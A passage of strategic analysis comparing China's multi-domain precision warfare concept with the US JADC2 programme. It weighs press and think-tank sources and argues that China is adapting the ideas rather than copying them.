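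The Chinese concept clearly resembles JADC2. Warrior Maven's *China's New "Multi-Domain Precision Warfare" Operational Concept "Mirrors" US Strategy* bases the comparison on the concept's combination of networks, AI, precision weapons and joint operations, but almost any rich country's armed forces plan to combine these. Shephard Media's *China’s multi-domain warfare concept could outpace US JADC2, warns ex-general* describes the Chinese concept as a response to the American one. The former general is James Terry, a senior vice-president at Cubic. He may be right, but Cubic sells systems for multi-domain operations and, like Wang Li's employer, stood to gain from the alarm.

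SOFREP, a military news site, compared the Chinese concept with Golden Horde, a US Air Force program for bombs that share data in flight and adjust to new information about their targets. SOFREP acknowledged that outsiders may not know whether the PLA was trying to copy the program, but it was more confident that China wanted to use AI and fast surveillance to redirect long-range weapons or make them more accurate.

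The best evidence for copying comes from Chinese authors, who describe kill chains and kill webs as American ideas and closely study the American programs. But the CNA study also shows Chinese researchers applying the ideas to their own problems. They hope that work on kill webs will help the PLA's services operate together, guide its purchases and identify the most important targets in an enemy's network. Some of the sensor and communication networks that might eventually support a Chinese kill web were built for civilian purposes such as emergency response.

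The Pentagon designed JADC2 mainly to make its own services share data, whereas Shephard Media describes a Chinese network meant to disrupt or destroy enemy networks. That aim comes from system confrontation, which PLA writers were discussing well before JADC2 existed. Part of the remaining similarity between the two concepts would exist without any borrowing, because every military with long-range missiles needs to send target data quickly from distant sensors to its launchers.

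Adaptation is therefore a better description than copying. The PLA can leave out whatever parts of JADC2 it doesn't need. For instance, the United States has spent years trying to connect its network to those of its allies, and China has far fewer allies to connect. An analyst who looks for a Chinese copy of JADC2 may therefore expect delays that the PLA might avoid.
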